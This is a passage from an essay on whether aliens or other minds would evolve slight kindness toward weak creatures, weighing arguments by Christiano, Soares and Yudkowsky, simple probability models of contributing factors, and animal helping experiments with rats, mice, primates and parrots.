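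This helps explain how slight kindness could last, but not how it started. Slight cruelty, or a slight fondness for smooth pebbles, could survive in the same way. Something has to extend concern for children and partners to beetles. The three main candidates are instincts that reach beyond their original objects, the habit of modelling other minds, and cultural norms.

### Instincts that reach too far

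Animals rarely have perfect information, so they respond to rough cues. Suppose a parent hears a cry that has a 10 percent chance of coming from her own young. Answering would reduce her reproductive success by 0.2 units, and ignoring her own young in danger would reduce it by 5. Ignoring the cry therefore carries an expected loss of 0.5 units, so she does better to answer, even though nine times out of ten she will find someone else's young. Selection can favour caring too widely when caring too narrowly would reduce reproductive success much more.

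This argument uses nothing specific to Earth, so it passes Mariscal's test. But which animals the instinct extends to depends on the cues that trigger it. Humans respond to large eyes and round faces, which puppies also have. A species that recognised its young by a unique smell would make fewer mistakes and might feel nothing for any other animal.

Emotions that evolved for dealing with partners could also extend to creatures that will never be partners. Trivers counted sympathy, gratitude, trust and some aspects of guilt among the adaptations that regulate reciprocity. Someone who feels sympathy for a friend in trouble may also feel it for a trapped bird. But Trivers also included dislike, suspicion and moralistic aggression, and these extend beyond partners too, as when people swear at cars that won't start. A species whose suspicion spread more easily than its sympathy could end up treating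 harmless creatures as enemies.

Some rules of reciprocity can lead a creature to help individuals that have never helped it. One is generalized reciprocity, which *Evidence suggesting that reindeer mothers allonurse according to the direct reciprocity and generalized reciprocity decision rules* describes as helping anyone if someone has helped you. In a small herd the benefit often comes back eventually, but the rule doesn't require the helper to calculate whether it will.

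A clever enough species could notice that an instinct was misfiring and try to correct it. People know that a puppy isn't their child, but most of them go on caring about it. They want the puppy to be happy, and knowing that this does nothing for their genes gives them no reason to stop. A species that consciously wanted to leave as many descendants as possible might see its concern for other animals as a bad habit. Nobody knows how often evolution produces such minds, and the human case isn't enough to tell us.

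### Minds that model other minds

To predict what someone will do, it helps to know what she wants and believes. Psychologists call the ability to work this out theory of mind. One way to do it is to imagine yourself in her position and use your own reactions as a guide. If imagining her pain is unpleasant, you have a reason to relieve it, and the same may be true of an injured animal's pain.

Most social intelligent species would probably gain from predicting each other, so some form of theory of mind is likely to be widespread. It is less clear that this ability leads to concern for others. A chess player can work out what his opponent wants without wanting her to have it, and a swindler needs to understand his victim. Even a mind that used its own feelings to predict others might enjoy their pain or learn to ignore it.

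Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, used computer simulations to study how theory of mind could help cooperation evolve. They designed a player called the Bayesian Reciprocator, which values its own payoff plus each other player's payoff multiplied by the probability, as it estimates it, that the other player follows the same rule. The researchers started this probability at 50 percent, so the player would give up 1 unit to give a stranger 3, because half of 3 is more than 1.

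For each choice it observes, the Bayesian Reciprocator calculates how likely a selfish player, an unconditional altruist or another Bayesian Reciprocator would have been to make it, then updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It also accounts for what the other player could have believed, since refusing to help a known cheat is different from refusing to help a cooperator. Players sometimes acted by mistake, usually 2.5 percent of the time. With that error rate and only two options, one clear refusal to help lowers the belief that the other player is a fellow reciprocator from 50 percent to about 2.5 percent, so giving up 1 unit to give that player 3 is no longer worthwhile.

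Earlier simulations had mostly repeated a single game, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by cheating but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead generated a new situation for every encounter, varying the number of options, how much the giver lost and how much the receiver gained. One player could give up some of its own payoff to help others or do nothing. Helping took 1 unit on average from the giver and gave the receiver about 6. The populations had ten players, some selfish, some unconditionally altruistic and some Bayesian Reciprocators. Players occasionally switched to a random type or copied another player's type, and they copied successful players more often.

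When pairs met privately, selfish players did best if each pair had fewer than three encounters. With three or more, Bayesian Reciprocators became the most common type. In games of nine encounters, they kept this lead as long as players made mistakes less than 30 percent of the time. They could also succeed when no pair met twice, if enough other players watched. Mistakes by these observers hurt them much more. Once observers misperceived 7.5 percent of actions, selfish players won even if every action was public.

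The researchers also tested Bayesian Reciprocators against established strategies, such as tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with populations of 100. Bayesian Reciprocators were the most common type under most of the conditions tested. The older cooperative strategies broke down when players made mistakes more than a tenth of the time, but Bayesian Reciprocators still did best at two to three times that rate.

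These results show that a mind able to infer motives may sustain cooperation where simpler strategies fail. Nothing in the simulation is specific to primates or Earth, so they could apply to any social species whose members meet repeatedly or watch one another. But the researchers chose which types could compete, and other types might evolve elsewhere.

The result concerns cooperation, not kindness. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues call their player a parochial cooperator because it values only the welfare of those it takes to be like itself. It gives almost no weight to the payoff of a player it believes is almost certainly not a fellow reciprocator. The unconditional altruists come closer to kindness, since they value everyone's payoff equally, but they were not the most common type in any of the conditions described above. The design also separates understanding from caring, because one part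 of the player's program works out what others want and another determines how much those wants count.

A completely powerless creature would never get to choose, so it could never reveal itself as selfish to the Bayesian Reciprocator. If the player gave it the usual starting belief of 50 percent, nothing would lower that belief and the player would go on helping it. But the researchers set the starting belief by hand and didn't let it evolve. In a world with many powerless creatures, a player that recognised them and gave them nothing would keep more of its resources and would probably leave more copies of itself.

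The simulation also didn't include a player that is selfish apart from a tiny regard for everyone, the kind of mind Christiano's claim is about. Such a player would differ from a selfish one mainly when helping required little or no sacrifice. The simulation therefore doesn't show whether selection would remove slight kindness.

### Norms about the weak

A community can praise or punish almost any behaviour that its members can observe. Suppose a villager loses 1 unit by feeding a stray dog, and gains 4 from her neighbours' goodwill if they hear about it. She benefits on average if the chance that they hear is greater than one in four. The neighbours reward her, so the dog doesn't have to. In this way, a norm can extend indirect reciprocity to creatures that have no reputation of their own.

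Any species with language and reputations could have norms, so this mechanism is about as general as indirect reciprocity. What the norms require is much less predictable. The same village could reward people for driving strays away or killing them, and people would have the same incentive to comply.

Kindness to an animal may reveal something about character, which is one reason to expect norms that favour the weak. If people who are gentle with animals also tend to be honest partners, their neighbours have a selfish reason to admire gentleness. This would apply to another species only if gentleness and honesty were linked there too. They might not be if its members were honest only because they calculated that honesty benefited them.

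The villager who feeds the dog for her neighbours' approval isn't being kind in the defined sense, and she may stop when nobody is looking. But if her children learn that decent people feed hungry dogs, they may come to want the dog to eat whether or not anyone finds out. The norm will then have produced real kindness, but only because human children tend to adopt the values of the adults around them. A species whose young learned the rules only to avoid trouble could keep the same norm for centuries without caring about dogs.

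## Whether human kindness is an accident of many details

Every route from cooperation to kindness depends on details, such as which cues arouse a parent's concern or what a village happens to praise. Soares thinks human kindness depended on so many of these details that other minds are unlikely to end up with anything similar. Christiano considered a similar list but concluded that a trait with so many possible causes is probably not very rare.

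### Soares's four propositions

Soares wrote *Niceness is unnatural* in 2022 to answer people who hoped that an AI would come to care about other agents if it was trained among them and rewarded for treating them well. Much of his argument is about evolution and human brains, so it bears on aliens too. He defended four propositions.

First, traits other than kindness could have brought the same evolutionary advantage. Kind ancestors left more children than unkind ones, presumably because other people trusted them and made alliances with them. Partly adopting an ally's wishes as your own is one way to win trust. You can also win it by having a reputation for honesty, by having a mind that others find easy to read, or by merging completely with the ally so that no separate interests remain to fight over. Yudkowsky similarly thought that aliens without sympathy might evolve an instinct to keep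 their promises, though they wouldn't like each other.

Humans have some of these alternatives as well as kindness. They guard their reputations, and many blush when caught lying. A species could probably manage without kindness, as Soares argued, but having another way to win trust doesn't stop kindness from evolving too.

His second proposition is that the human version of kindness is very detailed and depends on the conditions in which human ancestors lived. Even a species that wins trust by adopting its partners' wishes could do so in many ways. It might adopt all of those wishes or only a few, lose patience after one betrayal or after twenty, and be alert to some kinds of cheating but not others. Soares gave the example that power corrupts humans, and a different kind of power might corrupt an alien mind without humans knowing to guard against it. He concluded that if a very different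 mind filled in these details differently, the result would probably be far from what people call niceness. As with five fingers and the ability to grip, this is a good argument that few other species have the human version of kindness, but a weaker one that few have any version.

The third proposition is that empathy, an important part of human kindness, depends on quirks of the brain. Soares found it plausible that one such quirk is that people use the same mental machinery to understand others and themselves.

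Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in *Human Values Are Contingent*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that early humans used their own brains as a template for predicting friends and rivals. Their brains did not fully separate imagining a feeling from having it, on this account, which would explain why you may wince when you see someone drop a rock on her toe. In an earlier essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky considered why evolution produced sympathy rather than an abstract desire for relatives to get what they want. He argued that such a desire would need some definition of wanting, whereas sympathy was a short step from the existing machinery for mirroring other people's feelings.

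Alien brains may be nothing like human ones, but members of an alien species would probably resemble each other, so they could use the same shortcut. The third proposition therefore counts more heavily against kindness in minds that differ from everyone around them than in evolved species. The shortcut might not last, though, because a mind that learns from experience may at first react to another's pain as if it were its own, then learn to tell the two apart. Something else would have to sustain the reaction and extend it to creatures as different from the observer as a beetle.

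Soares's last proposition is that kindness may not survive reflection. He imagined a mind noticing that it cares about people it can see but not about people far away, as someone might save a drowning child in front of her and ignore a distant one. The mind could remove the inconsistency by caring about everyone or about no one. He also described a person who enjoys sneering at opponents but eventually stops because of a slight doubt about it. A small difference in how a mind reflects can therefore greatly change how it behaves.

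Reflection made someone nicer in that example, so the example gives no reason to expect kindness in particular to disappear. One reader replied that a mind which already valued altruism, and approved of valuing it, would try to resolve its conflicts without destroying its altruism. This would protect altruism only if the mind approved of valuing it before it started revising itself.

### Why sociopathy hasn't taken over

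Soares acknowledged that the failure of sociopathy to spread is evidence against his view. More generally, no simple change to human psychology seems to make people much more successful at reproducing. He also accepted that really caring about people, in a way they can check, is useful in human society as it is now.

This is evidence that caring about one's partners can persist once it is common, but not evidence of how often it becomes common. Driving on the left is stable in Britain because anyone who drives on the right risks a crash, yet most countries drive on the right. A population of honest calculators who felt no sympathy might be equally stable, because people who cared too much about others would do badly in it.

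The evidence is also about people who can choose their partners and avoid those who don't care about them. A fish can't refuse to deal with a fisherman who lacks sympathy. If sociopaths do badly because other humans detect them, that explains concern for other humans much better than concern for fish.

### Yudkowsky's list

A summary in If Anyone Builds It's *Maybe no matter what goal you train on, you get kindness out?* mentions three conditions that were plausibly important in human evolution: humans lived in tribal groups, and they had limited ability to deceive each other or to track how closely they were related.

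Human kindness may depend partly on our ancestors' imperfect ability to fake friendship and identify relatives. Members of a small group need allies. If they could fake friendship perfectly, they could get the benefits of having friends without caring about anyone. If they knew exactly who their relatives were, they could feel kinship only toward those relatives. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who became good at mathematics before they formed large groups. These aliens might have separate instincts for someone who shares 50 percent of their ancestry and someone who shares 12.5 percent, and form other alliances only by explicit agreement. They might never develop a general fellow feeling that could apply to anyone.

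In this account, human social feelings evolved before people were clever enough to solve the same problems by explicit reasoning, and friendship, romantic love and family love blurred together into general goodwill. Christiano pointed out that people can tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, and still care a little about all of them. Yudkowsky could reply that what matters is how well people could make these distinctions when the feelings evolved.

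The list also includes culture. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that Christian universalism, the belief that God made all people and gave them equal standing, helped end most slavery. They don't think history supports the idea that people would have come to believe in equal moral worth by any path, though they would like to think so. They add that nobody really knows whether a society can remain universalist for a century or two without a universalist religion.

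Universalism may not require Christianity in particular, since at least two other traditions also came to extend concern very widely. In the third century BCE, the Indian emperor Ashoka, a Buddhist, restricted the killing of animals and arranged medical care for them. In China, the followers of Mozi taught impartial concern for everyone, though they also appealed to the will of Heaven. But the members of both traditions were human, so these cases are little evidence about whether universalism could arise in other kinds of minds.

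Yudkowsky and Soares write that they would be "only saddened, not shocked" if just 1 percent of aliens cared about creatures like us. They don't offer the 1 percent figure as their best estimate. They are also discussing the belief that every sentient being deserves happiness, which is a much higher standard than spending a millionth of one's resources on the weak.

The 5 percent chance of nice aliens comes from Christiano's paraphrase of Yudkowsky, though another participant in the discussion recalled it as Yudkowsky's wild guess. Neither said how nice an alien had to be to count, so it's unclear how far the estimate conflicts with Christiano's view of very slight kindness.

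### Christiano's replies

Christiano described Yudkowsky's list as having about ten items. Besides the ones above, it included the human need to trade favours and the fact that evolution shaped people only briefly after they became clever. Christiano was unpersuaded because nobody had shown that the human version of each item was unusually good for kindness. To show that kindness needed a poor memory for favours, for example, one would have to explain why species with better memories usually end up less kind, not just how a poor memory could have helped.

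Christiano also observed that no process had ensured that humans would have an unusual number of features that promote kindness. If ten accidents made humans kinder, other species have probably had their own accidents that made them kinder. The number of those accidents and their combined effect might be larger or smaller than in humans, but he saw no basis for confidently predicting that the effect would be close to zero.

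The more independent ways kindness can arise, the less surprising it is in any one species. Biologists have proposed routes to altruism beyond helping relatives and exchanging favours, including one through friendship that Tooby and Cosmides describe in *Friendship and the Banker's Paradox*. Christiano listed five ways kindness could arise and thought it implausible to call kindness extremely strange.

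Adding more causes can also make species more alike. Suppose a single factor gives a species ten points of kindness, and half of all species have it. The other half will have none. Now suppose instead that there are ten independent factors worth one point each, and each occurs in half of all species. The average is still five points, but about 89 percent of species have between three and seven, and only one in 1,024 has none.

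Christiano did find one of Yudkowsky's arguments compelling. Evolution shaped humans mostly while they were, in his word, "dumb", and might have removed their kindness if it had continued after they became clever enough to do without it. But evolution would remove kindness only if it were a disadvantage, and selection against a tiny amount of it is close to zero. If a habit lowers reproductive success by one part in a million, selection needs about a million generations to make it much rarer, or 25 million years at 25 years per generation, even in a population large enough that chance doesn't interfere. A species that stayed clever for that long before building a civilization might lose its slight kindness, but one that went from stone tools to radio as quickly as humans did would probably keep it.

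### Ten factors

Christiano's example about causes works because the factors add together. If kindness instead required every factor to be present, each further factor would make it rarer. The two sides can therefore agree on the factors and still disagree enormously about how common kindness is.

Suppose there are ten independent factors, each present in half of all species. If a species needs all ten to be kind, about 0.1 percent of species will be kind. If any three are enough, about 95 percent will be, and if any one is enough, about 99.9 percent will be. The next table also shows the results when each factor is much rarer or much more common.

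| What a species needs | Each factor present in 10% of species | In 50% | In 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten factors | one in ten billion | 0.1% | 35% |
| At least three | 7% | 95% | almost 100% |
| At least one | 65% | 99.9% | almost 100% |

The figure Christiano attributed to Yudkowsky would fit a middle position. If each factor occurs in half of all species and a species needs at least eight of the ten to be kind, about 5 percent of species will be kind.

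Real factors are unlikely to be independent. Trading favours, needing allies and caring about reputation all go with living in small groups, so a species that has one of them will often have the others. Suppose half of all species live in such groups and have a 90 percent chance of having each factor, while the other half live mostly alone and have a 10 percent chance. Each factor is still present in half of all species, but the share with all ten rises from 0.1 percent to about 17 percent. The share with at least one falls from 99.9 percent to about 83 percent, and the share with at least three falls from 95 percent to about 54 percent. Correlation therefore makes kindness more common if a species needs every factor and less common if one is enough. If the ten factors always occurred together, they would amount to a single factor, and half of all species would be kind on any of these models.

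The list is also biased, because people who want to explain human kindness look for factors in human history. Suppose twenty factors promote kindness, each present in half of all species, and humans have ten of them. The list will contain those ten, and humans will appear to have been lucky on every factor. Another species will have only about five of the factors on the list, but it will also have about five that humans lack and would not think to include. It would be just as likely as humans to become kind.

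If every factor is essential, an incomplete list makes kindness seem more common than it is. People might overlook a necessary condition because they have never met a thinking creature without it. Adding ten missing conditions, each met by half of all species, would lower the estimated share of kind species from about one in 1,000 to about one in a million.

The human case is some evidence about which model is right. If humans are a random draw, and each factor occurs in half of all species, then human kindness is about 1,000 times as probable if one factor is enough as it is if a species needs all ten. Someone who gave the one-factor model a 1 percent chance and the ten-factor model 99 percent should raise the one-factor model to about 91 percent. If kind species were 100 times as likely as unkind ones to produce members who ask the question, the Bayes factor would drop from about 1,000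 to about 11, and the one-factor model would rise to about 10 percent instead.

Finding all ten factors in humans doesn't support the stricter model, because people wrote the list by looking at humans, which guaranteed that humans would have everything on it. If someone had drawn up the list before looking at humans, the finding would support the stricter model. Together with the finding that humans are kind, it would then leave the odds between the models unchanged, because a species that is kind and has all ten factors is equally improbable on both.

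Kindness probably needs several different things, each of which can come about in more than one way. A species might need a reason to notice what others want, a link between noticing and caring, and something that stops the caring from shrinking to relatives and partners. Suppose each requirement has three independent possible sources, any one of which is enough. If each source occurs in half of all species, about 67 percent of species will meet all three requirements. If each occurs in only a tenth, the share falls to 2 percent. In a model like this, the share depends less on the total number of sources than on how many can substitute for each other and how common each one is.

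### Contingent but common

One reader of Soares's essay "Niceness is unnatural" thought it should have been called "Niceness is contingent". The reader agreed that niceness depends on details but objected to the word "unnatural", arguing that nice values occur often and reliably in nature.

A trait can be common even if its details depend on accidents. The exact course of a river depends on the soil, the slope and where trees have fallen, so no two rivers have the same bends. But rivers that cross flat plains usually bend, because water wears away the outer bank of any slight curve and drops mud on the inner one. If kindness is like this, Soares could be right that nearly every detail of human kindness depends on accidents and still be wrong about how often species end up with some form of it.

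Another reader pointed out that ancestral conditions affected people's kindness only by shaping their minds. A mind with the same relevant structure would be kind whether that structure came from life in small tribes or from something else. Human history then matters only to the extent that other histories rarely lead to the same structure, and nobody has measured how often they do.

The river example is persuasive because people have seen thousands of rivers and understand why they bend. The reader's claim about niceness has less support. All the nice animals anyone has seen live on Earth, and much of what they do for each other benefits relatives or partners, so it may not be kindness in the sense that matters here.

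### How to tell the models apart

The most direct test is to find cases where one factor is missing. If kindness requires every factor, it should be absent in these cases. If the factors can substitute for one another, the missing one should make little difference. If their effects add up, kindness should be reduced but not eliminated, and it should increase gradually as a species acquires more of the factors.

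Differences between people provide a rough version of this test. A few people are born unable to feel physical pain, so they can't imagine a crushed toe from their own experience. They can still recognise pain in other people's faces and voices, and they aren't known for callousness. Some autistic people struggle to work out what others are thinking but care a great deal once they learn that someone is suffering. These cases suggest that people can be kind without at least some of the mechanisms that usually support kindness. Psychopathy is evidence against this, because people who feel very little for others seldom seem to become kind in some other way.

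Sweden is now one of the least religious countries and has fairly strict animal-welfare laws, so people there apparently still care about a wide range of beings despite having lost much of their faith. But Sweden was Christian for many centuries before that. A few more centuries of secular life would be better evidence about whether universalism needs religion to survive, but not about whether it needed religion to begin.

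All the human evidence is limited because a factor may have been essential for kindness to evolve even if people can now be kind without it. For example, someone born unable to feel pain still inherits a brain that evolved in creatures that felt it, and grows up among people who feel it. Every human also descends from ancestors who lived in small groups and couldn't calculate relatedness exactly, so comparing people can't show what would have happened without those conditions. That would require comparing lineages that had some of the factors and lacked others.

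## Whether other animals add independent cases

Other animals allow some of these comparisons. Rats live in groups but have no religion, many parrots keep the same partner for life, and octopuses mostly live alone. If several such lineages had become kind separately, humans would no longer be the only case. But species that share an ancestor tend to resemble each other, so a long list of helpful animals may contain far fewer independent cases than species.

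### How much a relative adds

Suppose you want to know the average height of men in a country, and you measure 15 of them. If the 15 are brothers, they will probably all be on the tall side or all on the short side, and the last few will tell you very little. Statisticians describe this with the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be as informative as the related ones you have. If every pair among *n* cases has the same correlation *r*, the effective sample size is *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). A correlation of 0 means that knowing one case tells you nothing about another, and a correlation of 1 means that it tells you everything. (This *r* is not the relatedness in Hamilton's rule.)

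The formula comes from the variance of an average. The average of *n* independent measurements has 1/*n* the variance of a single measurement. If each pair of measurements has correlation *r*, that fraction is instead (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*. The effective sample size is the number of independent measurements whose average would have the same variance.

Fifteen species with a correlation *r* of 0.5 count as 15 divided by 8, or about 1.9, independent cases. Adding more species hardly helps, because the result cannot exceed 1 divided by *r*, which is 2 here.

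| Correlation between cases | Two cases count as | Fifteen count as | Eight billion count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 15 | 8 billion |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Two distant lineages with a correlation of 0.1 are therefore worth almost as much as fifteen species with a correlation of 0.5.

The last column applies to humans. Suppose that nine-tenths of the variation in kindness among intelligent creatures is between species and a tenth is within species. The correlation between two humans is then 0.9, and eight billion of them count as about 1.1 independent cases. If most of the variation were instead within species, humans would count as more cases. Nobody can work out the right figure by studying only humans, because it depends on how much other intelligent species differ from us.

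Suppose a person is fairly sure that about 1 percent of species are kind, with a prior of Beta(1, 99). Finding fifteen independent kind species would raise her estimate to 14 percent. If the fifteen count as only 1.9 independent species, she should raise it to about 3 percent. This is a rough guide because it assumes that every pair of species has the same correlation, which isn't true in real family trees.

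Before Darwin, naturalists had less reason to worry about whether different species were independent cases. Many believed that living things regularly arose from non-living matter. Mariscal points out in a chapter of Dick's collection that each new kind of creature could then have served as a separate test of a general claim about life. Because all these creatures share a common ancestor, they count as one sample instead.

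### Replaying the tape

Convergent evolution, the separate evolution of similar traits in different lineages, offers a partial way around the problem. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if we could rewind and replay the history of life, the results would be radically different. We can't replay it, but two lineages that evolve the same trait from different starting points are somewhat like two runs of the experiment. *Convergent evolution as natural experiment* (Powell and Mariscal, 2015) examines when such cases are evidence about what would happen on another run or another planet.

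Powell and Mariscal think many popular examples of convergent evolution don't count as independent cases. *Anolis* lizards on separate Caribbean islands have repeatedly evolved the same few body types, each suited to a particular habitat. The islands are isolated from each other, but the lizards all started with nearly the same system for building a body, and that may explain why the results were similar. Powell and Mariscal call this Gouldian repetition, which happens when evolution repeats itself by working on inherited machinery that could easily have been different. They reserve "true convergence" for cases that don't depend on such machinery.

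The number of times a trait has evolved is therefore a poor guide. Insects and spiders have evolved to look like ants more than 70 times, but this could happen only on a planet with ants. Eyes that form images have evolved fewer times, but in animals as different as vertebrates, molluscs and jellyfish, and the laws of optics are the same everywhere. Even eyes are not entirely independent cases, because insects and vertebrates inherited a gene called *Pax-6*, which helps start eye growth, from a common ancestor. Powell and Mariscal argue that this doesn't undermine the evidence, because the gene isn't responsible for the particular features that make the eyes alike.

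They recommend asking how specific a trait is, how independently the lineages acquired it, and how common the necessary conditions are. "Helps others" is too vague to be of much interest, since a bacterium that releases a useful enzyme might qualify. Kindness as defined is more specific. If mammals and birds both had it but used different brain mechanisms, that would be a good sign it could evolve elsewhere. But if it could evolve only in animals that feed their young on milk, it would be no more common in the universe than those animals.

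Most of the roughly 70 lineages with simple eyespots never evolved a lens. Powell and Mariscal argue that even a few true convergences can still refute the claim that a trait would almost never appear again. That would be enough for Christiano's purposes, but someone estimating whether kindness occurs in 5 percent of species or 50 percent also has to count the lineages in which it never evolved.

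### Whose idea of fitness?

Some astrobiologists distrust this way of reasoning. Lineweaver and Chopra (2012), in *What Can Life on Earth Tell Us About Life in the Universe?*, argue that the safest guesses about alien life are the features that all life on Earth shares, such as being made of carbon compounds. On their view, we shouldn't expect to find dogs elsewhere, because dogs are a very small part of life on Earth. They consider sex, many-celled bodies and heads less secure guesses, because people expect these on the basis of "subjective notions of universal fitness".

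They mainly criticize lists of the "major transitions" of evolution, which usually end with human society and language. One could write such a list for any living species. A bird's list would end with flight, and a tuna's would leave out legs. The marine bacterium *Pelagibacter*, which they call the most abundant organism on Earth, is single-celled and reproduces asexually.

Anyone who sees sympathy growing steadily from rats to monkeys, apes and humans is probably mistaking the other animals for earlier stages of human evolution. Those animals have been evolving for as long as we have. Researchers also tend to test for the kinds of help that people recognise, such as opening a door or handing over food, so a species that helped its companions by scent might fail every test.

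But Lineweaver and Chopra's rule applies to life in general, and someone who asks how many civilizations are kind is already considering only intelligent life. Intelligence isn't common to all life on Earth either, so by their standard we shouldn't expect technological life elsewhere. The rule isn't fully reliable even for life in general, as they admit, since a trait could be universal on Earth only because of an ancient accident. Powell and Mariscal's approach takes better account of what a trait needs to evolve. It still allows wishful thinking about which traits are useful, which we can correct by looking at what animals actually do.

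### Rats at the door

In *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate trapped in a narrow tube. The free rat could release the other by tipping over a door, which took some force. Nobody trained it or gave it food for succeeding. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 rats learned to open the door regularly, usually after about a week. Only 5 of 40 did so in the control groups, where the tube was empty, held a toy rat, or was empty with a free cagemate behind a screen.

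The researchers also set out two tubes, one with a trapped cagemate and the other with five chocolate chips. The free rats opened both about equally quickly and left an average of 1.5 chips for the cagemate, though they could have eaten all five before freeing it. When the cagemate's tube was left empty, the rats ate nearly all the chocolate.

To test whether the free rats just wanted company, the researchers changed the apparatus so that the trapped rat escaped into a separate space. Nine rats went on opening the door for a cagemate for weeks, but gradually stopped opening it when the tube was empty. But all nine had already spent 12 days in the original setup, where opening the door brought them a companion. When sceptics repeated the experiment starting with the separate space, the free rats didn't learn to open the door. Trapped rats in those experiments often went back into the tube,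 which suggests they had stopped minding it. Experienced rats also kept operating the door even when this freed nobody.

Other results favour the sceptics. When Heslin and Brown (2021) let rats choose between helping and other chances for social contact, the rats showed no preference for helping. Rats will also release a companion from a pool of water, but Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues found that they did so partly for company and partly because they liked being near the pool. The question is still open, since researchers concluded from one later experiment that neither curiosity nor a wish for contact seemed to be the main motive. The rats in that experiment also kept opening the tube after it was empty, as if from habit.

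Even the original researchers didn't claim to have shown altruism in the psychological sense. They concluded that the free rat acts to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". A rat that opens a door because the squeaking upsets it is more like a man who moves away from a crying baby on a train than one who comforts it, although the rat's action does help the trapped rat.

Which strangers a rat helps depends on its upbringing. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* describes albino rats raised from birth with rats of another strain. As adults, they helped strangers of that strain but not strangers of their own, which they had never met. So relatedness did not determine whom they helped. This resembles the human instincts that extend too far, but also shows a limit, because rats did not help strangers from a strain they had no experience with.

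Mice may come closer to kindness. In 2025 Wenjian Sun and colleagues at the University of Southern California reported that mice respond to an unconscious companion by sniffing and grooming it, then by biting its mouth and pulling its tongue. This opened the airway, and the anaesthetised mice recovered sooner. The mice did this more for companions they knew and stopped once the other mouse began to move. In the same year, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a study of the brain activity involved when mice tend unresponsive companions.

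An unconscious mouse can't reward or punish anyone, but a familiar one may be useful after it wakes up. Sun's mice treated dead companions the same way, so they may have been reacting to stillness without any idea of what would help. Biting a motionless companion until it moves could have evolved because it works, whether or not the mouse cares about its companion.

Even if the most generous interpretation of all these experiments is right, they would add little to the number of independent cases. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues present their results as evidence for the "biological roots of empathy". They trace empathic concern to parental care and point to brain circuits and hormones that humans share with other social mammals. Sun's team found that the mice's behavior depended on oxytocin, a hormone that also affects human attachment. The more these animals resemble us because they inherited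 the same biology, the less we can infer from their helpfulness about lineages that didn't inherit it.

### Fifteen primates

Researchers who study many species can at least look for what the helpful ones have in common. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Human Hyper-Cooperation*, Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014) gave the same test to 24 groups from 15 primate species, ranging from lemurs to apes and including humans. An animal could use a handle to move a board with food on it within reach of its companions. *The roots of human altruism* explains that the board rolled back as soon as the animal let go, so the animal could never get the food itself. The researchers gave children a similar device in a clear plastic box.

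The amount of care that members of a species gave to others' young best predicted how often they fed each other. Burkart and colleagues concluded that a readiness to help without being asked arises whenever selection favours shared child-rearing, and that it arose in humans for the same reason. If they are right, kindness has at least one general cause that we could look for elsewhere.

The evidence for such a broad conclusion is thin. Eleven of the 15 species were represented by a single group, so one unusually friendly group could make its whole species look friendly. *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)* also points out that, apart from humans, all the cooperatively breeding species in the sample belong to the family of marmosets and tamarins. These monkeys probably inherited the habit from a shared ancestor. The comparison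 therefore contains about two separate origins of shared child-rearing, both in primates, and statistical corrections for relatedness can't increase that number.

Results from other experiments are also uneven. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists cotton-top tamarins and meerkats among the species that have shown no tendency to help, though both raise their young cooperatively. It also lists chimpanzees, but they have helped more in some other tests, where the recipient could ask for help.

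### Magpies, crows and parrots

Birds are a better place to look for separate origins. Their last common ancestor with mammals lived more than 300 million years ago, and cooperative breeding is much more common in birds than in mammals. *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* gives figures of about 15 to 25 percent of bird species and 2.5 to 3 percent of mammal species. One reason for the difference is that only female mammals produce milk, while any adult bird can bring food to chicks.

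Azure-winged magpies breed cooperatively and, as Burkart and colleagues would predict, gave food to their companions in a test like the one for primates. But *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports that in a different test, neither these magpies nor carrion crows passed their partners tokens that could be exchanged for food. Tokens have the advantage that the helper doesn't have to give up visible food, but the helper has to understand that its partner can exchange them, so a failure could mean indifference or confusion.

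African grey parrots passed a test of this kind. In 2020 Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern published an experiment with eight of them, which they also described in The Conversation's *African grey parrots help each other in times of need*. One parrot received ten tokens it could not exchange, while its partner in the next compartment could exchange tokens for food but had none. Seven of the eight greys passed tokens to their partner in their first trial, though they got no food for doing so.

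The control tests had either no partner next door or a partner that couldn't reach the experimenter. These controls matter because some animals just like passing things through holes. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* describes brown capuchin monkeys that moved tokens into the next compartment even when nobody was there. The greys, in contrast, passed more tokens when their partner could use them. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that macaws didn't help in the same test. Macaws are also clever, sociable parrots, so cleverness and sociability don't seem to be enough to make a parrot help.

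The obvious rival explanation is that the parrots were trading favours. The two greys swapped roles after each trial, and birds that had received more tokens gave more back. Trade can't explain the help given in the first trial, when the parrots didn't know they would swap roles, but a parrot might have evolved to help familiar birds because such birds usually return favours. In the Max Planck Society's *Prosocial and tolerant parrots help others to obtain food*, von Bayern attributes a related habit, tolerating unequal rewards, to the parrots staying with one partner for life and depending on each other.

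A further experiment supports the less generous interpretation. In *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm*, Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues (2019) offered eight greys a choice between a token that brought food to both birds and one that brought food only to the chooser. The chooser lost nothing by feeding the other bird, so even slight kindness should have made a difference. When the same bird always did the choosing, the greys did not behave generously. They may not have understood the tokens, but the finding is at least a reason not to treat the 2020 result as a fact about the parrots' character.

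If the greys do help for their partner's sake, they are probably the nearest thing in these experiments to an independent case, but they are only partly independent. Birds and mammals inherited related hormones and some of the same brain structures, and Powell and Mariscal warn that shared mechanisms like these can survive across enormous evolutionary distances. The greys also already knew the parrots they helped, and no experiment has shown that they would give a token to an animal very different from themselves.

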